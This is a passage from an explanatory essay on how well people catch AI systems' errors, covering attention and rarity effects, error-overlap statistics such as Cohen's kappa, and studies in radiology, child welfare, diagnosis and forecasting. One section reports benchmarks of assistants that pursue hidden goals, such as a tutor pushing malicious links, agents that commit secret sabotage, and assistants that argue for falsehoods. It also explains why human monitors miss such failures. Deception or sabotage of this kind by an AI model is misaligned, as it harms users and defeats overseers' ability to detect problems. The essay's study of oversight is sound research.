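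A gorilla is an unrealistic test because it would never appear in a real lung scan. In 2021 Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues repeated the experiment with medically important abnormalities. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a 9-centimetre breast tumour and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds of the radiologists missed the tumour and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better than less experienced ones.

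The researchers then gave the same scans to 30 other radiologists and asked them to look for a wider range of abnormalities. Only 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Radiologists can evidently recognise a breast tumour, so the difference came from the instruction. Asking someone to check one thing, such as whether an AI system has outlined a nodule correctly, may make them less likely to notice anything else.

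Some people may perceive more than they report. In recent experiments with members of the public, Makaela Nartker and colleagues found that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still guess the position or colour of an unexpected object better than chance. They seem to have had a weak impression of the object and a high threshold for reporting it. A supervisor would probably not act on such a weak impression, though a system like CONCERN might conceivably detect it.

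### The effect of rarity

Even when people know what they are looking for, they are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found something similar in a working clinic in 2013. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload over several months, so that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%.

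Much of this effect appears to be a change of threshold. People who rarely find anything come to expect nothing, so they need stronger evidence before they say something is wrong, and they stop searching sooner. In the model above, raising the threshold by about 0.65 increases the miss rate from 12% to 30%, with no loss of sensitivity. A higher threshold also reduces false alarms, and some increase is sensible when trouble is rare. But the threshold should stay low if a miss would do enough harm.

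Because of this effect, a person supervising an AI will probably catch a smaller share of its errors as the system improves and errors become rarer. A test in which half of the cases contain an error will overestimate the share the supervisor would catch at work.

A change of threshold may not be the main reason people miss very rare items. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in X-rayed luggage. In 2014 they reported that players found more than nine in ten of the objects that appeared in over 1% of bags, but only about one in four of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Forbidden objects of one kind or another were common in the game, so the players can't simply have got used to seeing nothing. They had probably not learned to look for the rarest ones. The players were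 mostly amateurs, and professional screeners may do better, but professionals also get little experience of objects that hardly ever appear.

### Explaining it away

People can also notice an oddity and then explain it away. In Klein's data/frame theory, this is a normal part of making sense of events, and it is sometimes the right thing to do. In one case he collected, a nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, which suggested low blood sugar. A quick test, her only objective evidence, gave a normal reading. She repeated it several times, wondered whether the test strips were faulty or she had washed the blood off wrongly, and finally asked a laboratory worker to take a proper sample. The baby's blood sugar was dangerously low, so she had been right to doubt the test.

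When the first idea is wrong, the same habit makes people hold on to it. In 2009 Jenny Rudolph, Bradley Morrison and John Carroll described how 39 trainee anaesthetists dealt with a simulated patient who became hard to ventilate during surgery. The breathing tube was partly blocked, but the signs also suggested bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Eleven trainees settled on a plausible wrong diagnosis and stuck to it, which researchers call a fixation error. Another 17 went from one possibility to the next without properly testing any, and two could hardly come up with a diagnosis or a treatment. Only nine thought of several explanations, tested them and ruled some out.

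All 39 trainees must have noticed that something was wrong, since the patient's condition made it obvious, but most failed to notice that their explanation for it was wrong. Kahneman and Klein think people are bad at this inward-looking task, although the patient's failure to improve was also an outward sign that the trainees could have used. Experienced anaesthetists might do better. But experts also know more ways to account for an inconvenient fact, and Klein's group suspect that this may make them more prone to fixation.

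Klein's group also predicted that each anomaly a person explains away makes the next one easier to dismiss, until something undeniable happens and the person abandons the frame all at once. If that is right, a series of small warnings is less likely to change someone's mind than a single large one. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test, but it fits earlier research on emergencies in nuclear plants and steel mills. Operators there held on to an assessment that had been reasonable at first, and the problem was often noticed by someone new to the situation, who had the same data but had not spent an hour defending an explanation.

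### Which anomalies a supervisor is likely to catch

In the successful cases, the expert knew very well what was normal, and the problem visibly departed from it. This helps explain how people can detect conditions they have rarely or never seen. A specialist who has seen a disease once in ten years has also seen about 20,000 patients without it, and those patients help them more than the single case does in noticing that someone is unusual. A parent who has seen a child through ten ordinary colds can notice an unusual illness in the same way. Likewise, a supervisor does not need to have seen an AI system's mistake before to catch it on an unfamiliar case.

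Knowing what is normal helps experts less where normal cases vary a lot. Almost any object might be in a suitcase, so an unusual one doesn't stand out. This knowledge also doesn't help if the expert is attending to something else, has stopped expecting the problem because it is so rare, or already has an explanation that seems to account for it. These conditions are common in jobs checking an AI system's output, where the system has usually been right and has just supplied an explanation. Klein's group suggested that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to spot the early signs of a problem than people who have to make their own.

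Some failures, like the damage to the skyscraper's heat shielding, leave no visible sign. Suppose a hospital's laboratory changes how it measures a blood chemical, so that dangerous levels now produce numbers that used to be reassuring. A program that predicts infection from those numbers will underestimate the risk, and a nurse who relies on the same numbers will see nothing unusual. Unless she has another source of information, such as the patient's appearance, she won't detect the problem, however good she is at noticing anomalies.

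## Measuring whether people and AI err on the same cases

Error overlap is the extent to which a person and an AI system are wrong on the same cases. For example, a nurse who relies on the same laboratory numbers as an AI system will misjudge the same patients. An organisation can measure the overlap by giving the person and the AI system the same cases separately and recording who was right on each.

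For cases unlike those the AI learned from, it helps to know how accurate the person and the AI each are, how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, and how much more often they err on the same cases than they would by chance. These measures can support different conclusions.

### A hundred unfamiliar cases

Suppose an AI system gets 60 of 100 unfamiliar cases right and a person gets 70 right. If their errors are independent, the person is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is, and so is right on 28 of the 40 cases the AI gets wrong. But if the two have learned from similar cases, the person might be right on only 14 of those 40.

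| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 4 |
| Only the person right | 28 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 26 |
| Right answers if the person decides every case | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers with perfect selective override | 88 | 74 |

In both columns, the organisation gets 10 more right answers if it hands every case to the person rather than the AI. It gains the cases that only the person gets right and loses those that only the AI gets right (28 − 18 in one column and 14 − 4 in the other). If it has to choose one of them to decide every case, it needs to know only how accurate each one is.

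Selective override means replacing the AI's answer with the person's on chosen cases only. If a supervisor could choose those cases perfectly, this would add 28 right answers with independent errors and 14 with overlapping ones. How often the person is right when the AI is wrong, 70% or 35% here, therefore limits how much a supervisor can add. With overlapping errors, even a flawless supervisor would get only 4 more right answers than the organisation would get by using the person's answers alone.

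Real supervisors fall short of the ceiling because they don't know which cases to override. When there are only two possible answers, a supervisor who overrides the AI at every disagreement is deciding every case, and gains 10. Suppose another overrides the AI on three quarters of the cases that only the supervisor has right, and on one quarter of those that only the AI has right. The gain is 21 − 4.5 = 16.5 with independent errors and 10.5 − 1 = 9.5 with overlapping ones. So when errors overlap, a supervisor who judges fairly well when to step in does slightly worse than one who ignores the AI.

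Overlapping errors also make agreement less reassuring. With two possible answers, the person and the AI agree on 54 cases if their errors are independent, and 12 of those shared answers (22%) are wrong. If their errors overlap, they agree on 82 cases, but 26 of the shared answers (32%) are wrong and nobody is likely to recheck them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on about 90% of cases even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

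κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means the person and the AI are both right or both wrong. If the person's accuracy is p and the AI's is q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In the example, this is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If their errors are independent, observed agreement is also 0.54, so kappa is 0. If their errors overlap, observed agreement is 0.56 + 0.26 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means the two are wrong on exactly the same cases, and a negative kappa means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

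Kappa helps explain why a person is right on few of the AI's errors. Someone who is right on only 35% of them may be right on only 35% of all cases, with a kappa of 0, in which case the organisation needs someone more skilled. If the person is right on 70% of all cases, they are skilled enough but have the wrong experience for the job. A colleague with the same overall score and a different background might be right on twice as many of the AI's errors.

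As long as the two accuracies stay fixed, kappa also determines the ceiling on selective override. A rise in overlap has to remove equal numbers of cases that only the person gets right and cases that only the AI gets right, since otherwise their scores would change. The share of cases that only the person gets right is therefore

p(1 − q) − κ(1 − chance agreement)/2

For the 100 cases, this comes to 28 − 23κ. Kappa cannot exceed 0.78 here, because two judges whose scores differ by 10 must disagree on at least 10 cases. At that limit, perfect override gains 10 cases, the same as handing over every case.

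### People and networks looking at odd pictures

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa, which they called error consistency, to compare people with 16 image-recognition programs. The programs were convolutional neural networks, the standard type at the time, trained on ordinary photographs. The human data came from earlier experiments in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others showed one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

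On the pictures with the wrong texture, kappa was 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.33 between one person and another, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. For these pictures, a second network would have been a poor backup for ResNet-50 and a person would have been a much better one, because people's errors were nearly independent of ResNet-50's.

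*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low kappa between people and networks at least partly to the large gap in accuracy. On the silhouettes, for instance, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and two judges with those scores can't have a kappa above 0.56. In the paper's comparison of networks with monkeys, kappa was 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys, so networks may not always resemble each other as closely as Geirhos and colleagues found.

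Newer networks may also share more errors with people. *LAION-C* (2025) tested several families of vision models on a new set of distorted images and reported kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between the models and people. Earlier tests used different images, so this doesn't establish a trend. But if developers make AI see more as people do, people will probably become less useful for catching its remaining errors.

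*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that kappa does not account for which wrong answer each judge gave. If the AI calls a cat a dog and the person calls it a chair, kappa counts this as agreement. The organisation would see two different answers and might ask someone else, so shared errors are most dangerous when both give the same wrong answer.

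### Nine sets of questions and 420 people

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a broader range of tasks than picture recognition in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, with 420 people recruited online, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer and its average stated confidence in that answer. At least three people answered each question and gave their confidence. They could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on those tools, so some of their answers may not have been fully independent of AI.

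The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the rules for combining answers and tested the rules on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the test questions, with people's answers decided by majority vote.

| Task and dataset | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Factual questions that may need several searches (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
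| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Spotting an assistant with a hidden goal (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Spotting an agent's secret sabotage (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Spotting an assistant that argues for falsehoods (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
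| All except SimpleQA Verified | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Xu and colleagues left SimpleQA Verified out when they combined people's answers with the model's, because the model made almost no errors on it. On the other eight datasets, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so replacing the model's answer in only those cases would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The best rule the researchers found handed a question to people only when the model's confidence was low enough and people's confidence was high enough. It reached 69.3% accuracy.

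That gain amounts to four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance. Three of the four were in FACTS Search, where people could search the web while the model answered from memory. Every FACTS Search question that only people got right was one that a simple search could answer. So most of the gain seems to have come from web search, and giving the model a search engine might have produced the same improvement.

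These percentages imply that people were right on roughly 29% of the model's errors and 60% of its successes, which gives a kappa of about 0.26. Some of that overlap arises because the datasets differ so much in difficulty. Almost everyone failed Humanity's Last Exam, which raises kappa even if errors within that exam are unrelated.

Individual people did worse than the model even on the 122 test questions on which it was least confident for each dataset. Without a majority vote, people got 28.4% of these right and the model got 37.7%, so handing them all to people would have lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. But people were right on 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so choosing perfectly between their answers and the model's would have reached 49.7%. The model's low confidence indicated that it was likely to be wrong, but not that people were likely to do better.

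Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on these questions to 38.3%. Most of the improvement was on questions the model had got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On those it had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. When the model's suggestion was wrong, people still adopted it 61% of the time. An organisation that measures how often people working alone make the same errors as an AI may therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they will catch once they see its answers.

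### Detecting deception

The tasks in the three deception datasets are perhaps the closest to what a supervisor of AI may have to do. Participants read a record of an AI assistant's actions and said whether its behaviour was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, for example, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get users to click on a suspicious link or reveal somebody's email address.

People beat the model on only one dataset, Hidden Agenda, by one record out of 60. But people and the model made few of the same errors. People caught manipulation that resembled ordinary social tricks, such as steering a conversation towards an email address, while the model caught technical threats, such as dangerous links presented as study material. On SHADE-Arena, exactly one of the two was right on about 60% of the records, which implies a kappa below zero. Taking the correct answer whenever either had it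 would have raised accuracy from 58% to about 80%.

This looks very promising, but it may partly reflect different thresholds for calling a record suspicious. About two thirds of the SHADE-Arena records contained sabotage, so someone who called every record suspicious would have scored 67%, better than either the people or the model. If one judge called everything suspicious and another called nothing suspicious, they would never be wrong on the same record, and perfect override would give 100%, although neither could tell sabotage from honest work. A low kappa on a yes-or-no task therefore isn't enough to show that two judges know different things. Showing that also requires checking each judge's false alarms and misses separately. Xu and colleagues' examples from Hidden Agenda do suggest a real difference in knowledge there.

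The model's confidence did not help to choose between them. Its AUC for separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones was about 0.5 on the deception tasks, which is chance, compared with about 0.8 on a mixture of all the tasks. The researchers also had the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about, but all 17 deception records tested this way came out wrong. In one, a tutor was pushing a malicious link, but the model turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, and nobody was asked about the tutor.

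It is hard to say what this implies for experts. The participants had experience evaluating AI but were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and Xu and colleagues say experts might give very different results, especially on the science questions. A chemist would surely get more of the chemistry questions right, but if the chemist and the model had learned from the same textbooks, many of those extra right answers might be on questions the model could already answer.

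It is also unclear who the experts on AI deception are, because few people have examined thousands of records and then learned which assistants were deceptive. Fraud investigators might do well on manipulation that resembles ordinary fraud, but that would need testing. The results also come from one model, and the questions were not chosen to be unlike its training data. Some may have been in that data.

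### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

An earlier experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), reported in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, did choose off-distribution cases. They suspected that previous studies had been unfair to people, because researchers usually split a dataset at random and test the AI on cases just like those it learned from, which leaves people little to add.

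Liu and colleagues built simple statistical models for three tasks. Two were to predict from criminal defendants' records whether someone would break the terms of pretrial release (the ICPSR dataset) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). The researchers trained these models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and also tested them on younger ones. The third task was to identify a person's profession, out of five, from a short biography (BIOS). They trained that model on biographies of at least 281 characters and also tested it on shorter ones. For each task they recruited 1,296 online workers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the accuracy of the AI and of workers who had no help from it.

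| | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release (ICPSR) | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession (BIOS) | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

People came much closer to the AI's accuracy on the unfamiliar cases. With the defendants, this was because the AI's accuracy fell further than people's did. People's accuracy also fell, even though they had not been trained only on older defendants, so younger defendants were probably harder for both people and the AI to predict. Part of the AI's fall may reflect harder cases rather than distribution shift. The researchers had also chosen the age limits to make the AI's fall as large as possible.

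Most of the workers saw the AI's explanations during training, its predictions during the test, or both. None of these arrangements made them significantly more accurate than the AI alone, even on unfamiliar cases. Their best results for younger defendants were slightly better than the AI's, but the difference could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions. With two possible answers, this is the proportion of the AI's errors that people also made. In both defendant tasks it was lower for unfamiliar cases, as the argument for human backup predicts, but in the biography task it was not. However, people's accuracy on younger defendants was so close to the 50% expected from guessing that sharing fewer errors may mean little. Two people who guess by tossing separate coins also make independent errors, and the pair would be right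 75% of the time if they always chose the correct answer when they disagreed.

These workers were not judges or probation officers, who might know things about young defendants that the data leave out. But experts would have had little more to notice, because the records had only seven columns. The experiment shows that people can't necessarily help just because the AI has become less accurate.

### When the topic changes

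In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (July 2026), Byun and Wilder asked what someone can safely do without knowing how good the AI is on a new type of question. They considered numerical forecasts, whose errors have a size and direction, so they used the correlation between human and AI errors instead of kappa. Their decision-maker starts with a person's forecast and wants to adjust it towards the AI's using a rule that is guaranteed to help on average.

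If the decision-maker knows exactly how both forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in the AI's forecast is useful. Without that knowledge, the guarantee requires

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's forecasts is error, γ must be below 0.20. For a better forecaster, whose share of error is 10%, γ must be below 0.05. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or less, and the AI's forecast only needs some minimum covariance with the truth. The mathematics is the same when an organisation starts from the AI's forecast and wants to add a person's, so the more accurate the AI is, the less the two errors can overlap.

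Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation in two collections of forecasts. It was 0.22 between people and GPT-5-mini on the results of 43 social science survey experiments, and 0.96 between people and GPT-5 on questions from a forecasting benchmark. The 0.96 is hard to interpret because two forecasters who both give an event a 50% chance will always err by the same amount in the same direction, whatever they know. The human forecasts on the benchmark also had a mean squared error of 0.51, while answering 50% every time would have given 0.25 on yes-or-no questions. The smaller positive correlation on the survey experiments seems more informative.

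They also tested whether a relation learned on some topics holds on others. For each topic, they fitted a formula combining the human and AI forecasts on all the other topics, then applied it to that topic. They compared this with a formula fitted on part of the topic itself. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, for some of the survey topics.

| Topic left out | Formula from other topics | Formula from the same topic |
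|---|---|---|
| Immigration attitudes | 2.94 | 0.47 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.62 | 0.39 |
| Credibility of sexual misconduct claims | 20.46 | 13.28 |
| Agenda setting | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Gender norms | 14.03 | 14.40 |

For immigration and race, the error was more than six times as large when the formula came from other topics. For agenda setting and gender norms, the formula's source made almost no difference. On benchmark questions about closing prices, the formula from other topics did better, perhaps because it was fitted to more data.

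Anyone can check how closely human and AI forecasts move together on a new topic before the outcomes are known, so Byun and Wilder looked at whether a change in this relation signaled that the formula would fail. On the survey topics, it did not do so consistently. The relation changed more for gender norms, where the formula worked well, than for immigration, where it failed badly.

The 43 experiments covered ten topics, so some of these comparisons rest on only a few studies. A borrowed formula can also fail for reasons other than error overlap, for example if the AI exaggerates every effect on one topic. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a division of labour that works on known topics will work on a new one.

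### Why familiar cases do not settle it

On familiar cases, a person and an AI have both learned roughly the right patterns. Many of their remaining errors come from poor data, borderline cases or, for the person, a lapse of attention, and often they have little reason to make these errors on the same cases. On unfamiliar cases, missing or outdated knowledge causes additional errors. Whether the person shares the AI's errors of this kind depends on what else the person has learned, which their results on familiar cases may not show.

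Suppose a hospital tests its program and two nurses on 1,000 adults. The program is right about 900 and each nurse about 850. All their errors are independent, so each nurse is right about 85 of the program's 100 errors. The hospital then starts treating newborns. On the first 100, the program gets 60 right and each nurse gets 70 right. The nurse who has worked with newborns before is right on 28 of the program's 40 errors, while the nurse who has only worked with adults is right on 14. The hospital could not have predicted this difference from the adult results, which were identical for both nurses. If it pooled all 1,100 patients, the nurses would be right on 81% and 71% of the program's errors, a gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 35 among newborns alone.

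The hospital would therefore have to test the nurses on many newborns. If the program made 40 errors and a nurse caught 14 of them, the nurse's observed rate would be 35%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The hospital would need about 800 newborns to collect 40 errors from a program that was right 95% of the time. Once it had known outcomes for that many, it could retrain the program on their records, and newborns would no longer be unfamiliar to the program.

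## What studies show about people on cases that defeat AI

A hospital that can't test its nurses on enough newborns can still look at how people elsewhere have done on cases where AI failed. The results will depend on who had seen such cases before. The newborns were new to a program trained on adults but routine for a neonatal nurse. A rare disease is often more familiar to an AI system that has learned from published reports of it than to a doctor, who may never have seen it, and a new virus is unfamiliar to both.

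Studies have covered all three kinds of novelty, and people seem to do much better with some kinds than with others. Those who argue for human backup usually seem to have cases like the newborns in mind.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best real-world evidence on cases where only the machine fails comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible child neglect or maltreatment. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of later trouble, such as another report or the child's removal from home. The county later discovered that a fault had replaced some facts about families with zeros, so workers had seen wrong scores. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the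 scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Among families that should have received the tool's highest warning, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

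Workers did less well with scores that were too high. The highest warning required them to get a supervisor's approval before deciding not to investigate a call. They investigated 66% of all calls with this warning and 57% of those that received it by mistake, though some of those families may have warranted a visit anyway. At lower scores, workers showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

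The conditions were unusually favourable. The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after its launch would do as well. They also judged the displayed scores mainly by comparing them with what the tool would have shown with the right data. The study is good evidence that people can make up for a tool's missing information when they have that information themselves. It provides much less evidence about whether they would catch a mistake in what the tool had learned.

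### The broken leg

Meehl described the extreme version of this situation in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% accuracy whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, but anybody can see that the professor will stay at home.

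The person overriding the formula here can do so without expert intuition because they know one decisive fact and understand how it affects the outcome. In the lens model, this kind of knowledge contributes to C, the part of a person's accuracy that the formulas don't capture.

Meehl worried that people would find too many exceptions like the broken leg. The likelihood ratio used in the study of doctors' hunches shows how strong a fact must be to justify overriding the formula. If the formula is right 90% of the time, the odds that it is wrong on a given night are 1 to 9. When the two errors are equally bad, a fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to turn up on nights when the formula is wrong as on nights when it is right. A broken leg easily passes this test, but a cold or a poor review of the film probably doesn't. If the formula were 99% accurate, the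 fact would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Supervisors therefore need stronger reasons to override a more accurate system.

People don't seem to apply such a strict standard. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could override it. They concluded that clinicians identified too many exceptions, and that more of their corrections were wrong than right.

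"Broken leg" cases, in which an unusual fact makes a model's usual prediction wrong, may also be becoming rarer. A modern language model would understand the significance of such a fact if somebody mentioned it in the notes. People's remaining advantage in these cases comes mostly from facts that have not reached the system, such as a caller's tone of voice.

### How long an advantage lasts

Distorted pictures used to be a standard example of something people handle easily and machines do not. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks the same photographs with added noise, blur or reduced contrast. As the distortion increased, the networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but still did very badly on others. For example, training on black and white specks did not help with grey noise,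 although the two look similar to people.

By 2021 most of the gap had closed. Geirhos and a larger group compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images, using more than 85,000 human answers. The best models, some of them trained on enormous collections of images, did better than people on most of the sets. One objection was that such collections probably contain many distorted pictures, so the test images were no longer new to the models. The LAION-C test therefore uses distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, and the best models still matched or beat the best human participants.

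In many of these experiments, people saw each picture only briefly, and they might do better with more time. Even so, a human advantage over AI that seemed to reflect something deep about human vision lasted only a few years. An organisation that relies on such an advantage would have to remeasure it whenever its AI system changes.

### When people see the AI's answer first

In the picture experiments, people worked alone. Someone supervising an AI system usually sees its answer before deciding, which can lead them to make a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

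In a 2025 study by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten real patients from hospital records and judged whether each was heading for an emergency. Sometimes they also saw an AI prediction, an explanation of it, or both. Accurate predictions helped, but misleading ones made some patients hard to judge, even though the participants had the skill to judge them easily on their own. The most misleading predictions did more harm than the most accurate ones did good, and explanations did not prevent that harm. Most participants were students, however, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how well experience protects against misleading predictions.

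In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates helped when the AI was confident and made the radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's medical history, which the AI did not use, did help them.

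Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the evidence. They gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own impression. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image, which amounts to ignoring that the AI and the radiologist may err on the same cases.

The radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain, which is a problem because those are the cases a hospital is most likely to refer to a person. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone. If a hospital refers the uncertain cases, it should probably hide the AI's estimate, at least until the radiologist has formed an opinion.

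The hotline workers resisted wrong scores better than the nurses resisted wrong predictions. One plausible reason is that the workers had information from the call that the tool lacked, while the nurses had much the same records as the AI. No study has compared the two situations directly.

### Rare diagnoses

Rare diseases reverse the positions, because AI systems train on a medical literature that describes thousands of them.

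*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a separate language model with access to the full case supplied the results. If the original report did not mention a test, this model generated a plausible result so that a missing one would not be a clue to the diagnosis. A diagnosis counted as correct if it would have led to essentially the right treatment.

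The 21 doctors in the study had a median of 12 years' experience. Each attempted about 36 of the 56 most recent cases. Overall they got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%. OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of all 304 cases right with simple instructions. When it played a panel of five doctors, one of whom had to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, it got 80% to 85.5%, depending on its budget for tests. Most of the recent cases were published after the models' training data ended, and the panel did about as well on the recent cases as on the older ones, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

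The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All of them were generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist, and they could not consult books, colleagues or the internet, because the published answers were online. Other doctors had already solved every case, which is how the journal could print the answers. Because none of the patients was healthy, nobody could measure how often the AI would diagnose a rare disease in a person with a cold.

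A generalist doctor working from memory is still not a good backup for the AI on such cases. If the AI is wrong on about 20% of them, the doctor is right on 20%, and their errors are independent, the doctor has the right answer to only about 20% of the cases the AI gets wrong, or 4% of all cases. To be useful, the doctor would also have to know which cases those were.

Internet search helps doctors less than one might expect. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose five cases each, with internet search alone or with search plus an AI model trained on rare diseases. Of the 76 who finished, half had no more than four years' experience. Without help, both groups had got 11% to 13% of diagnoses right. The group with search alone then got 28.0% right, and the group that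 also had the AI got 49.4% right in about the same time.

The doctors with the AI were also surer of their mistakes. They reported high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group. With the AI, the share of all diagnoses that were wrong but less confident fell from about 52% to 17%. But the share that were wrong and confident, which people are less likely to check, rose from about 20% (a 72% error rate × 27.1%) to about 33% (a 50.6% error rate × 65.9%).

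Doctors may be at a disadvantage on more ordinary cases too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared doctors with several AI systems on 150 primary-care cases. On an exploratory scale from 0 to 100, the doctors scored 66.9 for their choice of tests and 61.2 for initial treatment, while Opus, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 90.3 and 86.6. The doctors were rated poor or very poor on 20.7% of cases, and Opus on 4.7%. Unfamiliarity with rare diseases therefore can't fully explain the gap.

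### Where the AI's coverage ends

AI systems also have limited knowledge of rare diseases. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model ranked the right disease first when answering from memory. They then gave the model a written diagnostic procedure, developed with clinicians, and tools for searching medical databases.

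| Cases | Model from memory | With procedure and search tools |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,243 public test cases | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Those with a disease missing from a standard catalogue | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients whom standard investigation had failed to diagnose | 16.7% | 20.4% |

Most of the diseases in the second row were recently discovered or poorly indexed, so the model's training data probably contained little about them. When the model could search, it did as well on them as on the rest. What is in a model's training data is evidently a poor guide to what it can handle when it can search.

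Searching helped far less with the patients in the last row. They came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illnesses doctors have been unable to diagnose, and many had atypical symptoms affecting several organs. A database can supply facts about an obscure disease, but it may not help much if the patient's symptoms don't match the description.

These patients are perhaps the clearest example in medicine of people succeeding where AI mostly fails. The network's specialists had diagnosed all of them, though this is partly because the study included only patients the network had diagnosed. The specialists could also examine the patient and order new genetic tests, while the model worked from a description. Still, a hospital that needs a backup for such cases would clearly do better with a network of specialists than with whichever doctor is on duty.

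### Forecasting a new disease

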